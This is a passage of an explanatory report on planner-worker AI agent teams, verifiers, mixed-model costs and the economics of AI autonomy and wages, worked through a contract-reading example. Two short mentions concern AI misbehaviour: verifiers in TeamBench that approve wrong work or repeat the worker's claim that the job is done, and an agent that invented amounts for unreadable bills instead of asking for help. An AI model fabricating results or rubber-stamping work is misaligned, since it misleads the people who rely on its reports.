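Still, a plan supplied as text did little good. On SWE-bench, the same model solved 36% of problems with a plan and 38% without one. When software enforced the plan by sending out each step in turn, the success rate rose to 44%. On ALFWorld, enforcement raised the success rate from 48% to 84%, or to 92% when the software tried several complete plans and kept the best result. For the contract job, these results favour using a program to send each contract to a reader and record the result, rather than giving an agent a page of instructions to read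 them all.

An orchestrator directing workers did best on SWE-bench for all three models. Kim and colleagues had found that such teams did slightly worse than single agents on the same benchmark. The difference fits their idea of a ceiling, since their single agents solved 52% of the problems on average, while those in the newer study solved 13% to 38%. The weakest of the three models gained most from the team, more than doubling its score. The teams may also have used more tokens, so this evidence is only suggestive.

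### How errors add up

Long jobs are fragile because small error rates compound. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the job succeeds 60.5% of the time (0.99^50). If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.998^50).

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, both from one step to the next and between the worker and the check. The results on effective team size make the second assumption doubtful when the worker and the check use the same model. If the check misses half of the worker's errors because it has the same weaknesses, and catches 80% of the rest, it catches 40% overall and the job succeeds 74% of the time.

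Handing work over reduces the gain. If a team needs ten handovers to make the check possible, each can lose something essential up to about 4% of the time before the team does worse than one unchecked agent. That leaves a fair amount of room for poor messages. But a separate verifier could also review one agent's undivided work, which would bring most of the 90% without the ten handovers. Cognition's reviewer is close to this arrangement, and the benefit depends on how well verifiers perform.

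In the contract job, the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. A reader with a 4% error rate gets 40 of the 1,000 contracts wrong. These mistakes are scattered across suppliers, and some overstate the payments due while others understate them. Suppose instead that the planner writes that a volume rebate counts only if the supplier has already paid it, but the finance manager wants to recover the rebates that suppliers failed to pay. If 300 contracts have unpaid rebates, the readers can follow the instruction perfectly and get all 300 wrong, always in the supplier's favour.

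An auditor who rechecks 50 contracts at random should find about two of the scattered errors, leaving 38 uncorrected. The sample would also contain about 15 of the rebate contracts. An auditor working from the planner's definition would pass all of these, but one who asked what the firm wanted to recover would see the problem at once and could correct all 300 by changing one sentence. The firm should therefore have someone other than the planner approve the definition before the reading starts.

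A single agent could adopt the same wrong definition and apply it just as widely. It is somewhat more likely to notice the mistake, because it sees the contracts themselves, while a planner sees only what the readers send back. But a single agent can change its interpretation between contract 1 and contract 900 without saying so, whereas new readers all start from the same written rule.

### What would settle the question

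A better experiment would give one agent and a team the same current model, the same verifier, and the same total number of tokens, including those used for messages. The jobs would be too long for a single context window, and the agents would have to decide for themselves how to divide them. Kim and colleagues equalised much of this but used short tasks, while Anthropic and Cursor ran long jobs without equalising the tokens.

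Training could also change the answer. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate prompts, and expects developers to train models for teamwork instead. If trained agents learn which decisions other agents need to know about, Yan's argument will be much weaker. Larger contexts would help the single agent, though Garg warns that they also leave more room for irrelevant text.

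A firm can run its own trial without waiting for this research, by having people check some contracts and then running one agent and a team on them. If the team failed as badly as it did on PlanCraft, about 40 contracts for each arrangement would normally show it. Telling 96% accuracy from 98% would take more than 1,000 contracts for each, which is more than the whole job contains. If the trial shows no clear difference, one agent with a separate check has the advantage of being easier to build and leaving the firm fewer messages to inspect when something goes wrong.

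## What dividing the work costs, and which role needs the better model

A firm that divides a job between a planner and workers must choose a model for each role. Cursor's SQLite runs favoured an expensive planner with cheap workers, but they covered only one task and a few combinations of models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice more systematically. Its benchmark suite, AgentCARD, runs all 16 planner-worker pairings of four models on five sets of tasks. The models are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Some runs also use smaller models that anyone can download and run on rented machines.

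In every pairing, the planner reads the task and a list of software functions, then writes numbered steps, each naming a function and its inputs. Its instructions are to leave the worker no decisions. The worker is still an agent, because it follows the plan over many turns, reads each result and tries something else if a call fails. AgentCARD therefore compares cheap models with expensive ones and provides no evidence on whether a tool could do the worker's part.

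### Where the money goes

AgentCARD adds up the cost of each role to get a cost per task. For a model that the firm pays for by the token, a role costs

(new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Cached input is text the provider has kept from an earlier request. For a model on rented machines, a role's cost per task is the rent for its processors divided by the number of tasks completed. Four processors at $1.87 an hour each cost $7.48 an hour, so if they finish 1,000 tasks in an hour, each task costs about three-quarters of a cent. The study assumes 1,000 tasks run at once. Running them one at a time would cost 1.9 times as much. The formula leaves out people's time and the cost of mistakes.

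The workers cost a median of 6.3 times as much as the planner, with large differences between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Worker's cost for each $1 spent on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Looking up and entering data in patient records | $2.10 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Fixing software | $4.30 |
| FinanceBench | Answering questions from company filings | $6.20 |
| MCP-Atlas | Varied jobs that need many software functions | $10.20 |
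| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics, with Python for calculations | $13.80 |

Workers cost more than planners because they keep rereading the same text. In one FinanceBench run, the planner wrote 634 tokens per task, while the worker read 239,071 because it reread the record of earlier results on every turn.

The workers cost 6.3 times as much as the planner, so they account for 86% of the bill, and even a free planner would save only 14%. In Cursor's cheapest run, however, planning took about two-thirds of the bill. Cursor's planners kept revising their plans for hours, while AgentCARD's planner writes a short plan before the work starts. A firm will save less from cheap workers if the job needs constant replanning.

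### Mixed pairs against single-model pairs

Jiang and colleagues found that mixed pairs occupied the cost–accuracy frontier on all five benchmarks. The frontier consists of the teams that no other team beats on both cost and accuracy.

| Benchmark | Best mixed pair (planner, then worker) | Score and cost per task | Best pair using one model twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4%, $0.042 | GLM-5.1: 72.4%, about twice the cost |
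| MedAgentBench | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 | 93.3%, $0.011 | Opus 4.6: 93.3%, about six times the cost |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0%, $0.009 | Qwen3.5-27B: 57.3% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6%, $0.108 | Opus 4.6: 80.2%, $1.283 |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2%, $0.021 | GPT-5.4: 68.2%, higher cost |

Mixing models raised accuracy by about 8 points on two benchmarks and made little or no difference on the other three, where it mainly saved money. Luck could explain some of this, because 12 of the 16 main pairings use two different models. To check, the researchers chose the best pairing on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Their choice matched the overall best pairing on four benchmarks and came second on FinanceBench, so luck is probably not the main explanation.

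The paper's headline gain of 44 points is much larger than anything in the table because it comes from a weaker comparison. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.4 in both roles solved 68.2% of problems and MiniMax in both roles solved 20.2%. A firm could match the mixed pair's cost per task by sending about a quarter of its problems to the GPT-5.4 team and the rest to the MiniMax team. This would solve 32.2% of them, 44 points less than the mixed pair. The mixed pair's gain over the best single-model team a firm could get for the same money is 8 points.

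The largest loss was 36 points, when Opus 4.6 planned for GLM-5.1. That pair solved 32.0% of the software problems, although each model solved more than 66% when it filled both roles. According to one passage in the paper, the gain of 44 points and the loss of 36 came from the same two models with their roles swapped. The detailed results contradict this, with a loss of 8.1 points when MiniMax planned for GPT-5.4. Swapping those two models' roles still lowered the score from 76.2% to 48.1%, so who plans matters.

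The margins of error are probably wider than the 2 to 3 points given in the paper. All eight software scores with GLM-5.1 as the worker are multiples of 4%, as they would be on a test of 25 problems. If the test had 25 problems, the 36-point loss comes from eight successes where about 17 were expected, and chance could move such a score by nearly 20 points either way.

### Which role to upgrade

AgentCARD measures the benefit of upgrading each role with a Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the contributors. It averages what each upgrade adds over every order in which a firm could make the upgrades. The paper's example uses a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger one from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B. Their FinanceBench scores were:

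- 28.7% with the small model in both roles
- 20.0% with the large model planning and the small one working
- 60.0% with the small model planning and the large one working
- 57.3% with the large model in both roles.

Upgrading the planner lowers the score by 8.7 points if it is upgraded before the worker (from 28.7 to 20.0) and by 2.7 if it is upgraded after (from 60.0 to 57.3). The planner's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −5.7. Upgrading the worker adds 31.3 points if it is upgraded first and 37.3 if it is upgraded second, so its Shapley value is 34.3. The two values add up to the 28.6 points gained by upgrading both.

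A firm using these models for questions about company filings should therefore spend its money on the worker. The FinanceBench scores are consistent with a test of 150 questions, and with that many, a loss of 5.7 points could easily be chance, so the figures don't show that a better planner does harm.

The next table gives the same measure for all five benchmarks, first for upgrades between small open models and then for an upgrade from MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1.

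| Benchmark | Small open models: planner / worker | MiniMax to GLM: planner / worker |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | +29.0 / +3.0 | +11.7 / +5.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (Qwen models) | +20.0 / −0.5 | +25.3 / +22.6 |
| MCP-Atlas | −1.5 / +12.6 | +1.4 / +2.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | −3.1 / +28.1 | 0.0 / +3.1 |
| FinanceBench | −5.7 / +34.3 | 0.0 / +6.0 |

The planner matters most for medical records, where the main difficulty is choosing the right request to send, while the worker matters most for reading long documents or doing long calculations. Most of the values are much smaller for the stronger models, so a firm that already uses good models would often gain little from upgrading either role. Reading contracts is closest to FinanceBench, which suggests that the readers need the better model if the firm can afford only one.

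### Evidence for the planner

An earlier study, *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It gave planner–worker pairs 84 office tasks, such as changing a rent payment, posting a Slack message or finding a restaurant. One pair completed 71.8% of the tasks when GPT-5-mini planned for the weaker GPT-5-nano, but only 48.7% when the models swapped roles.

Applying AgentCARD's measure to their published scores gives a similar answer for two of the model families:

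- Upgrading from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini is worth 17.8 points in the planner's role and −5.3 in the worker's.
- Upgrading from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash is worth 20.9 points for the planner and 13.9 for the worker.
- Upgrading from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 is worth −0.2 for the planner and 3.0 for the worker.

The DeepSeek models are about equally good at these tasks, so there was little to gain from putting the better one in either role. The Gemini result shows that a good planner cannot always make up for a weak worker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, the system completed 69.0% of the tasks when 2.5 Flash was the worker and 48.6% when 2.0 Flash was.

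The two studies probably disagree because they give the planner different amounts of work. In PEAR, the planner can inspect the calendar or the bank account, see what the worker did and plan again. Removing the planner's memory of earlier steps lowered most pairs' scores by 10 to 30 points, while removing only the worker's memory made little difference. AgentCARD's worker does most of the checking and replanning itself. A firm should therefore give the better model to whichever role has to judge new information. Dong and colleagues did not report costs, so we can't tell from their study whether a better planner is worth the money.

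*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) also found that a strong planner helps a weak worker. Its workers operate a computer through the screen. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded on 25.0% of tasks alone and 58.3% with Opus 4.6 managing several copies of it. A firm that can pay for Opus 4.6 also needs to know how well Opus would do alone, which this comparison doesn't show.

*OrchBench* (2026) suggests that a better planner is better at specifying who needs which information. The study simulates teams following plans by a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a weak one, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. Gemini's plans scored 0.247 higher on a measure of how much information reached the end of the job. When the simulation filled in every missing handover and stopped losing information when agents summarised, both planners scored about 0.933. This result partly follows from the measure itself, which counts only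 information lost in these two ways. It still suggests a simple remedy for the contract job, which is to have ordinary software send every reader the full discrepancy rule and all of the supplier's amendments, so that this doesn't depend on the planner.

### A small model in charge of larger ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong reversed the usual arrangement by training a small planner, with 8 billion weights, to hand out work to larger models. At each step, the planner can search the web, run code, or pass a question to a specialist model or to GPT-5. On customer service tasks, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of the steps.

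Unlike AgentCARD, this study includes a single-agent comparison, in which GPT-5 did the same tasks with web search and code. The cost column covers the first two tests.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | FRAMES (research questions) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
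| Untrained 8B model directing others | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
| Trained 8B model directing others | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

The trained planner did slightly better than GPT-5 alone for less than a third of the cost. The saving is much harder to dispute than the lead, which is doubtful on the customer service test because Su and colleagues could not reproduce the 84.2% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.

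GPT-5 did far worse as a planner than it did alone, because it kept handing work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The untrained small model made the opposite mistake and sent most of its work to GPT-5, which kept its scores fairly high but saved little. Knowing when to delegate seems to be a separate skill from answering questions, and a firm can't assume that the best available model has it.

The researchers taught this skill by reinforcement learning. A run received no reward if its answer was wrong, and otherwise its reward depended on cost, speed and which models the user preferred. According to NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems*, the training used only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts. Synthetic problems are easy to produce for questions with known answers, but would be harder to produce for disputed rebates, where people may disagree about the right answer.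 The trained planner also kept its lead over untrained ones when the researchers replaced the models it could call. Without GPT-5 in the new set, however, it scored only 22.0% on the academic questions.

### What a verifier adds

Jiang and colleagues also tested teams with a verifier, which reads the plan before the work starts and can send it back to the planner up to twice. They ran these teams on MCP-Atlas.

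| Planner | Verifier | Worker | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | MiniMax-M2.7 | 69.9% | Not listed |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
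| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |

GPT-5.4 raised the score by nearly 14 points when it checked GLM's plans, and it added little cost because checking a plan takes fewer tokens than writing one. GLM lowered the score by 5 points when it checked GPT-5.4's plans. The researchers conclude that a verifier is worth paying for only if it could write a better plan than the planner. This fits most of the results in the table, but GLM also raised the score by 4.6 points when it checked its own plans. The best team beat the best pair without a verifier by only 3.4 points, which could be chance.

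Verifiers did much worse at judging finished work in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The planner could read the full requirements but not touch the files, the worker could change the files but saw only a brief, and the verifier compared the worker's evidence with the requirements. When verifiers gave a verdict on wrong work, they approved it 49% of the time, ranging from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the worker's claim that the job was done. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

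These verifiers were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may do better. But a firm should be wary of saving money on the verifier. In the contract job, using a strong model to check the discrepancy rule once would be better than using a cheap one to approve 1,000 tables.

### Mixed teams against one undivided agent

AgentCARD compares divided teams only with each other. The Opus 4.6 baseline that a mixed pair beats is itself a pair, in which one copy of Opus plans and the other does the work. A single Opus agent that planned as it went would not have to coordinate with another agent, and might do better or worse than either pair. AgentCARD does quote success rates of about 50% for single agents running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on MCP-Atlas, but these come from the benchmark's own leaderboard. The teams ran in different software, so the gap between their success rates and the single agents'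 may have little to do with dividing the work.

TeamBench included a single agent with full access to the requirements and files. On 155 tasks, the team scored only 0.5 points higher on average, a difference that could be chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three-fifths. Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference, because the single agent was unlucky on some of its worst tasks, and a second attempt at those would usually score higher. But the comparison between models also suggests that teams help more when the single agent is weaker. Haiku 4.5 gained 16.7 points from working as a team, while Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, gained 2.2.

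Kim and colleagues also tested three small models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in all 27 combinations of planner, worker and verifier. A Google planner with an Anthropic worker and verifier passed 26.7% of the tests for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for $39.58. That difference in accuracy is only about three successes in 75 runs. An all-OpenAI team passed 18.7% for $2.09. Which company made the planner had no clear effect on the results, but using an Anthropic worker raised the pass rate by about 3 points.

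AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, a developer's test from April 2026, favours the single agent more strongly. It had models build a small chat application and scored the results out of 100. Opus 4.7 alone scored 97 in 18 minutes for about $4. The developer then offered strong models a cheaper subagent and urged them to use it, but none did in seven runs.

In the next round, the planner was not allowed to write code, so it had to delegate. These teams scored 90 to 95, and most took longer than Opus alone. In a third round, Opus directed the cheaper model Kimi K2.6 through hand-built scripts. The pair matched the score of 97 but took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $5 to $7. Kimi accounted for only 37 cents of that. The rest was spent on Opus writing assignments and reading results, and it did not appear in the worker's log. A firm that counts only the workers' tokens could easily miss such costs.

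AkitaOnRails's results don't quite support the developer's conclusion that mixing models isn't worthwhile and that Opus alone is best "on every metric". Opus with Haiku 4.5 cost $3.49 and scored 90, and Opus with GLM-5.1 scored 93 in 13 minutes for about 50 cents plus a subscription. Replacing GPT-5.4 alone with a GPT-5.4 planner and a lower-effort worker cut the bill from about $16 to between $1 and $3, for a score of 94. The developer tested only one small application, whose parts depend closely on one another, and warns that the conclusions "may invert" for large batches of independent tasks, which would include reading 1,000 contracts.

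### The contract job at April 2026 prices

AgentCARD lists prices per million tokens from April 2026. Opus 4.6 cost $5 for text it read and $25 for text it wrote, while MiniMax-M2.7 cost $0.40 and $1.60. Suppose each contract is 10,000 tokens long and an agent reads it about three times, so the agent reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per contract, while the planner reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 over the whole job.

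If Opus does both jobs, the planner costs $1.50 and reading the contracts costs $175, for a total of $176.50. If MiniMax reads the contracts instead, the reading costs $13.60 and the total is $15.10. The firm saves $161.40, or about 91%.

Now suppose that MiniMax gets 4% of the contracts wrong and Opus gets 1% wrong. These rates are invented, but they are plausible for a task of this kind. The cheap readers make 40 mistakes and the expensive ones make ten. The saving disappears when an error costs more than

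saving per contract / difference in error rates = $0.1614 / 0.03 = $5.38

The planner's bill and the number of contracts cancel out. If the error rates were closer, say 4% and 3.5%, the limit would rise to about $32.

Most errors in this job would cost more than $5.38. If a clerk earns $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes to reread a contract, correcting a mistake costs $10, not counting the time spent finding it. A mistake that nobody finds costs whatever the supplier overcharged. A missed $500 rebate would cost as much as the cheap model saves on about 3,100 contracts.

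Developers often compare systems by cost per correct result, which is the bill divided by the number of correct results, but this measure ignores the cost of wrong answers. By this measure, the cheap readers do far better, at 1.6 cents per correct contract against 17.8 cents. In the ToolOrchestra tests, a small model with no search or code cost about 1.5 cents per correct answer, roughly a tenth of the trained planner's figure, but got about 86% of the questions wrong. A firm should instead compare total cost, which is the model bill plus the number of errors multiplied by the cost of each error.

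Using a tool might save more than changing the model. If the terms are all in one place, a tool can read each contract once, taking in 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The job then costs $76.50 with Opus throughout, $100 less than with Opus agents. Using cheaper models as readers also saves less in this case, and errors cancel that saving if each one costs only $2.31.

The firm could also have two cheap models from different developers read every contract and send Opus the ones they disagree on. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, this would cost about $42 and leave two or three errors, fewer than Opus alone. If they shared half their mistakes, it would cost about $36 and leave about 20 errors. Since models often share mistakes, the firm would need to measure the overlap before relying on this.

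### The missing comparison

To settle the question, a study would run four arrangements on the same tasks: a strong model as a single agent, a cheap model as a single agent, a strong planner with cheap agents as workers, and a strong planner with cheap tools as workers. It would count every token, including the planner's and those used in failed attempts, and record which errors the system flagged and which it presented as correct, because the two kinds have very different consequences. AgentCARD's software already runs several models on shared tasks, so adding the two single-agent arrangements should be fairly easy.

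A firm could run the same test on its own contracts. It would need about 420 contracts with known answers to reliably tell a 4% error rate from a 1% rate. A clerk would need 140 hours to prepare them, which at $30 an hour costs $4,200, about 26 times what the cheap readers could save on 1,000 contracts. The test makes sense for a firm that checks tens of thousands of contracts a year, but a firm with a single batch of 1,000 should probably pay the $176.50.

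## What AI autonomy does to output and wages

If one firm gives its contract reading to agents, wages elsewhere hardly change, but if most firms do, a clerk's pay depends on what other work she can do, and a finance manager's pay depends on how many agents she can direct. Gwern claims that firms will replace AI tools with agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) ask who gains if he is right, and what would change if AI could only give advice.

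### Knowledge hierarchies

Ide and Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, start from a model of the firm that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a solver, who knows more and spends all her time on these exceptions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described this practice, known as management by exception, in 1924 when he wrote, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." The adviser strategy in software has the same structure.

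In the model, a person's knowledge *z* is the share of problems she can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Nobody can tell in advance how hard a problem is, so each one starts with a worker and takes up her whole day. A solved problem is worth 1. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of the solver's day, whether or not she knows the answer.

A worker of knowledge *z* needs help with a share 1 − *z* of her problems, so she uses *h*(1 − *z*) of the solver's day. The solver's day is full when *n* workers satisfy *n* × *h*(1 − *z*) = 1, which gives

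n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

Suppose *h* is 0.1. Workers with knowledge 0.5 ask about half their problems, so each uses 5% of the solver's day and one solver can support 20 of them. If she has knowledge 0.9, the firm solves 90% of its 20 problems and makes 18 units a day. The same 21 people working alone would make 20 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 10.9 units.

In the contract job, readers can settle 95% of the contracts. If the finance manager handles each exception in half the time a reader spends on a contract, she can support 40 readers.

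### AI as a worker or an adviser

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can do whatever a person with that knowledge can: take problems as a worker, help others as a solver, or work alone. Non-autonomous AI can only advise people, either because it lacks the ability to do more or because regulators forbid it. The model treats the AI's knowledge and its autonomy as separate.

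The paper also assumes that computing power is abundant, so there are more AI agents than people could direct or consult. Some agents must then work alone. An agent with knowledge 0.8 produces 0.8 a day working alone, and competition sets its rent at the same amount.

A person of knowledge 0.9 can support 50 of these agents, since *n*(0.8) is 50. Together they make 45 units a day. She pays 40 in rent and keeps 5, more than five times what she would make alone.

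When the AI is the adviser, twenty people of knowledge 0.5 share one AI solver and make 20 × 0.8 = 16 units. After they pay a total rent of 0.8, each earns 0.76. If the AI is non-autonomous, spare computing power has no other use, so its rent falls to zero and each person earns 0.80.

These are wages in a firm that does use AI advice. Whether people would want to work there depends on what they earned before.

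### Who gains and who loses

The next table applies the paper's formulas to an economy in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *h* is again 0.1. Before AI, the most knowledgeable 5% of people are solvers, and everyone else works with one of them. Even someone who can solve nothing alone earns 0.85, because her solver can deal with 95% of her problems. An AI adviser with knowledge of 0.8 would be worse than a human solver, so nobody would use it and wages would not change.

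| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Autonomous AI of 0.8 | Autonomous AI of 0.97 | Advice-only AI of 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 5.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.26 |

With autonomous AI at a knowledge level of 0.8, total pay rises by about 73%, but about 81% of people earn less than before. The paper proves that total pay always rises with autonomous AI and that the most knowledgeable always gain, provided asking for help is easy enough. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is knowledgeable enough, which in this economy means a level of about 0.946 or more.

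Ide and Talamàs call autonomous AI basic if it knows about as much as a worker did before AI, and advanced if it knows about as much as a solver did. An AI with a knowledge level of 0.8 is basic here. It makes workers cheap and solvers scarce, so people between 0.80 and 0.95 switch from routine work to solving exceptions. Those who remain workers do worse, partly because the best solvers have left to direct AI. An AI at 0.97 is advanced and makes solvers cheap, so people between 0.95 and 0.97 switch to routine work, while the least knowledgeable get better help than before. The same AI could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one where people need less knowledge to become solvers.

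Restricting AI to advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work and its help is free to them. The most knowledgeable people lose the AI workers they could have directed and may face cheap AI competition in their own role. In the table, the top person's pay falls from 1.94 to 1.26.

Output is always higher with autonomous AI. This is almost an assumption, since a ban on autonomous work leaves idle some computing power that could have produced something. The model is more informative about how pay changes, though the size of the changes depends heavily on *h*. The most knowledgeable person earns 1/*h* with autonomous AI. If *h* is 0.5, as in the paper's illustrations, her pay rises only from 1.58 to 2.

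### The cost of checking

In this model, a worker always knows whether she has solved a problem. But the agent that invented amounts for unreadable bills did not ask for help, so a solver who reviewed only the problems referred to her would never have seen the mistake.

Suppose the person who directs 50 agents must also check every result they mark as correct, and that each check takes as long as answering a request for help. Each agent then takes up a tenth of her day instead of a fiftieth, so she can direct only ten. If agents still rent for 0.8, her pay falls from 5 to 1, barely more than she would earn working alone. If a check takes a fifth as long, she can direct about 28 agents and earn 2.8. So most of the gain from directing agents depends on how quickly a person can check their work.

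*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) includes this cost. If AI completes a share *r* of a firm's tasks, the workers' time falls from 1 to

(1 − r) + r(v + pw)

where *v* is the time to check a result, *p* the chance that it is wrong and *w* the time to redo it. If AI does 60% of the tasks, checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, and people must redo one result in ten from scratch, workers save 42% of their time instead of 60%. The firm also has to hire people who know at least as much as the AI, or they could not check it. This makes the AI less useful to the least knowledgeable, who in Ide and Talamàs's model can simply take its advice.

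Wages can also rise as people able to verify AI's work become scarce, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes. The finance manager would then earn more for her ability to tell a good reading from a merely plausible one, even if she directed fewer agents.

### A strong AI over cheap AI workers

Ide and Talamàs never put AI in both layers of a firm. All their AI agents have the same knowledge, so an AI solver could not help an AI worker. This excludes the arrangement Cursor tested, with a strong planner and cheaper workers. They justify assuming a single AI by arguing that customers move to the best model available, but they also show that a weaker model can survive if it needs much less computing power.

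In the model, a firm with AI in both layers can produce more from the same computing power than strong or weaker agents working alone. Suppose a strong agent has knowledge 0.9, and a weaker one has knowledge 0.5 and needs a fifth of the computing power, about the ratio of Haiku's price to that of Opus. One strong agent can support 20 weaker ones. Together they produce 18 units with the computing power of five strong agents, or 3.6 units per strong agent's worth of computing power. With one strong agent's worth, weaker agents working alone produce 2.5 units, and a strong agent working alone produces 0.9.

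If only the cheap AI existed, an expert with knowledge 0.9 could direct 20 agents and earn 8. Once the strong AI can do her job, competition raises the rent on computing power and her pay falls to 3.6. She still earns far more than she would alone, but competition from AI planners removes more than half of that gain. The pay of a person with knowledge 0.5 rises from 0.50 to 0.72, because the cheap agents competing with that person now cost more. The finding that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable is less certain if AI can also plan.

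### Unemployment and firms without people

Nobody loses a job in Ide and Talamàs's main model, because it assumes there are always more problems than people and agents can take on. That assumption fits a firm with a backlog better than one with exactly 1,000 contracts. In an extension where computing power exceeds the work available, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, drop several of these assumptions. The three economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind let AI form firms of its own and let customers run out of demand. They also separate competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. Competence raises output per worker at any size of firm. Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. If *c* is its members' average coordination, the best size in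 their example is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

With *c* at 0.75, that is six members. As *c* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit.

The example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both tasks. Specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 before AI arrives. What happens next depends on the kind of AI:

- An AI about as capable as the average person lowers these wages to 2.90 and 1.30, but everyone keeps a job.
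- An AI that beats everyone at coding and writing, but coordinates no better than before, leaves coordinators earning more than specialists, 0.48 against 0.39.
- An AI whose coordination exceeds 1 puts some of the coordinators out of work, while all the specialists keep their jobs.

These wages depend on invented numbers, including the 0.25 that people can get without a job. When the researchers raise that 0.25 to 1 and let AI's coordination improve gradually, all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once when *c* reaches about 0.85, because AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones. The paper presents its scenarios as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

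The coordinators are a counterexample to Ide and Talamàs. In a knowledge hierarchy, the people who know the most are the ones who gain from directing AI. Coordinators can know little about the work and still earn more than specialists because they help AI agents work together. A finance manager's future pay may depend on whether she mostly directs AI using her own expertise or helps AI agents work together.

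### When neighbouring steps should go to AI together

Both models treat each problem as separate, but most jobs are sequences of steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a sequence AI should do before a person checks the result. They call AI a tool when a person checks every step, and a semi-autonomous agent when it completes a chain of several steps and a person checks only the last.

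If AI succeeds at a step with probability *q* and each check takes time *t*, the person expects to spend *t*/*q* on it, because she sends the AI back until it succeeds. For a chain, she spends

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where *t* is the time to check the last step. A longer chain fails more often but needs only one check per attempt.

The paper gives an example with three steps. The names here come from the contract job, and the times are in minutes.

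| Step | By hand | Check of one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Cheapest on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather a supplier's amendments | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Interpret an odd clause | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Enter the terms in a table | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

Using the fastest method for each step takes 35.4 minutes in total. Having AI do all three steps and checking only the table takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI should therefore interpret the clause even though a person does it better, because stopping for her would interrupt the automated sequence.

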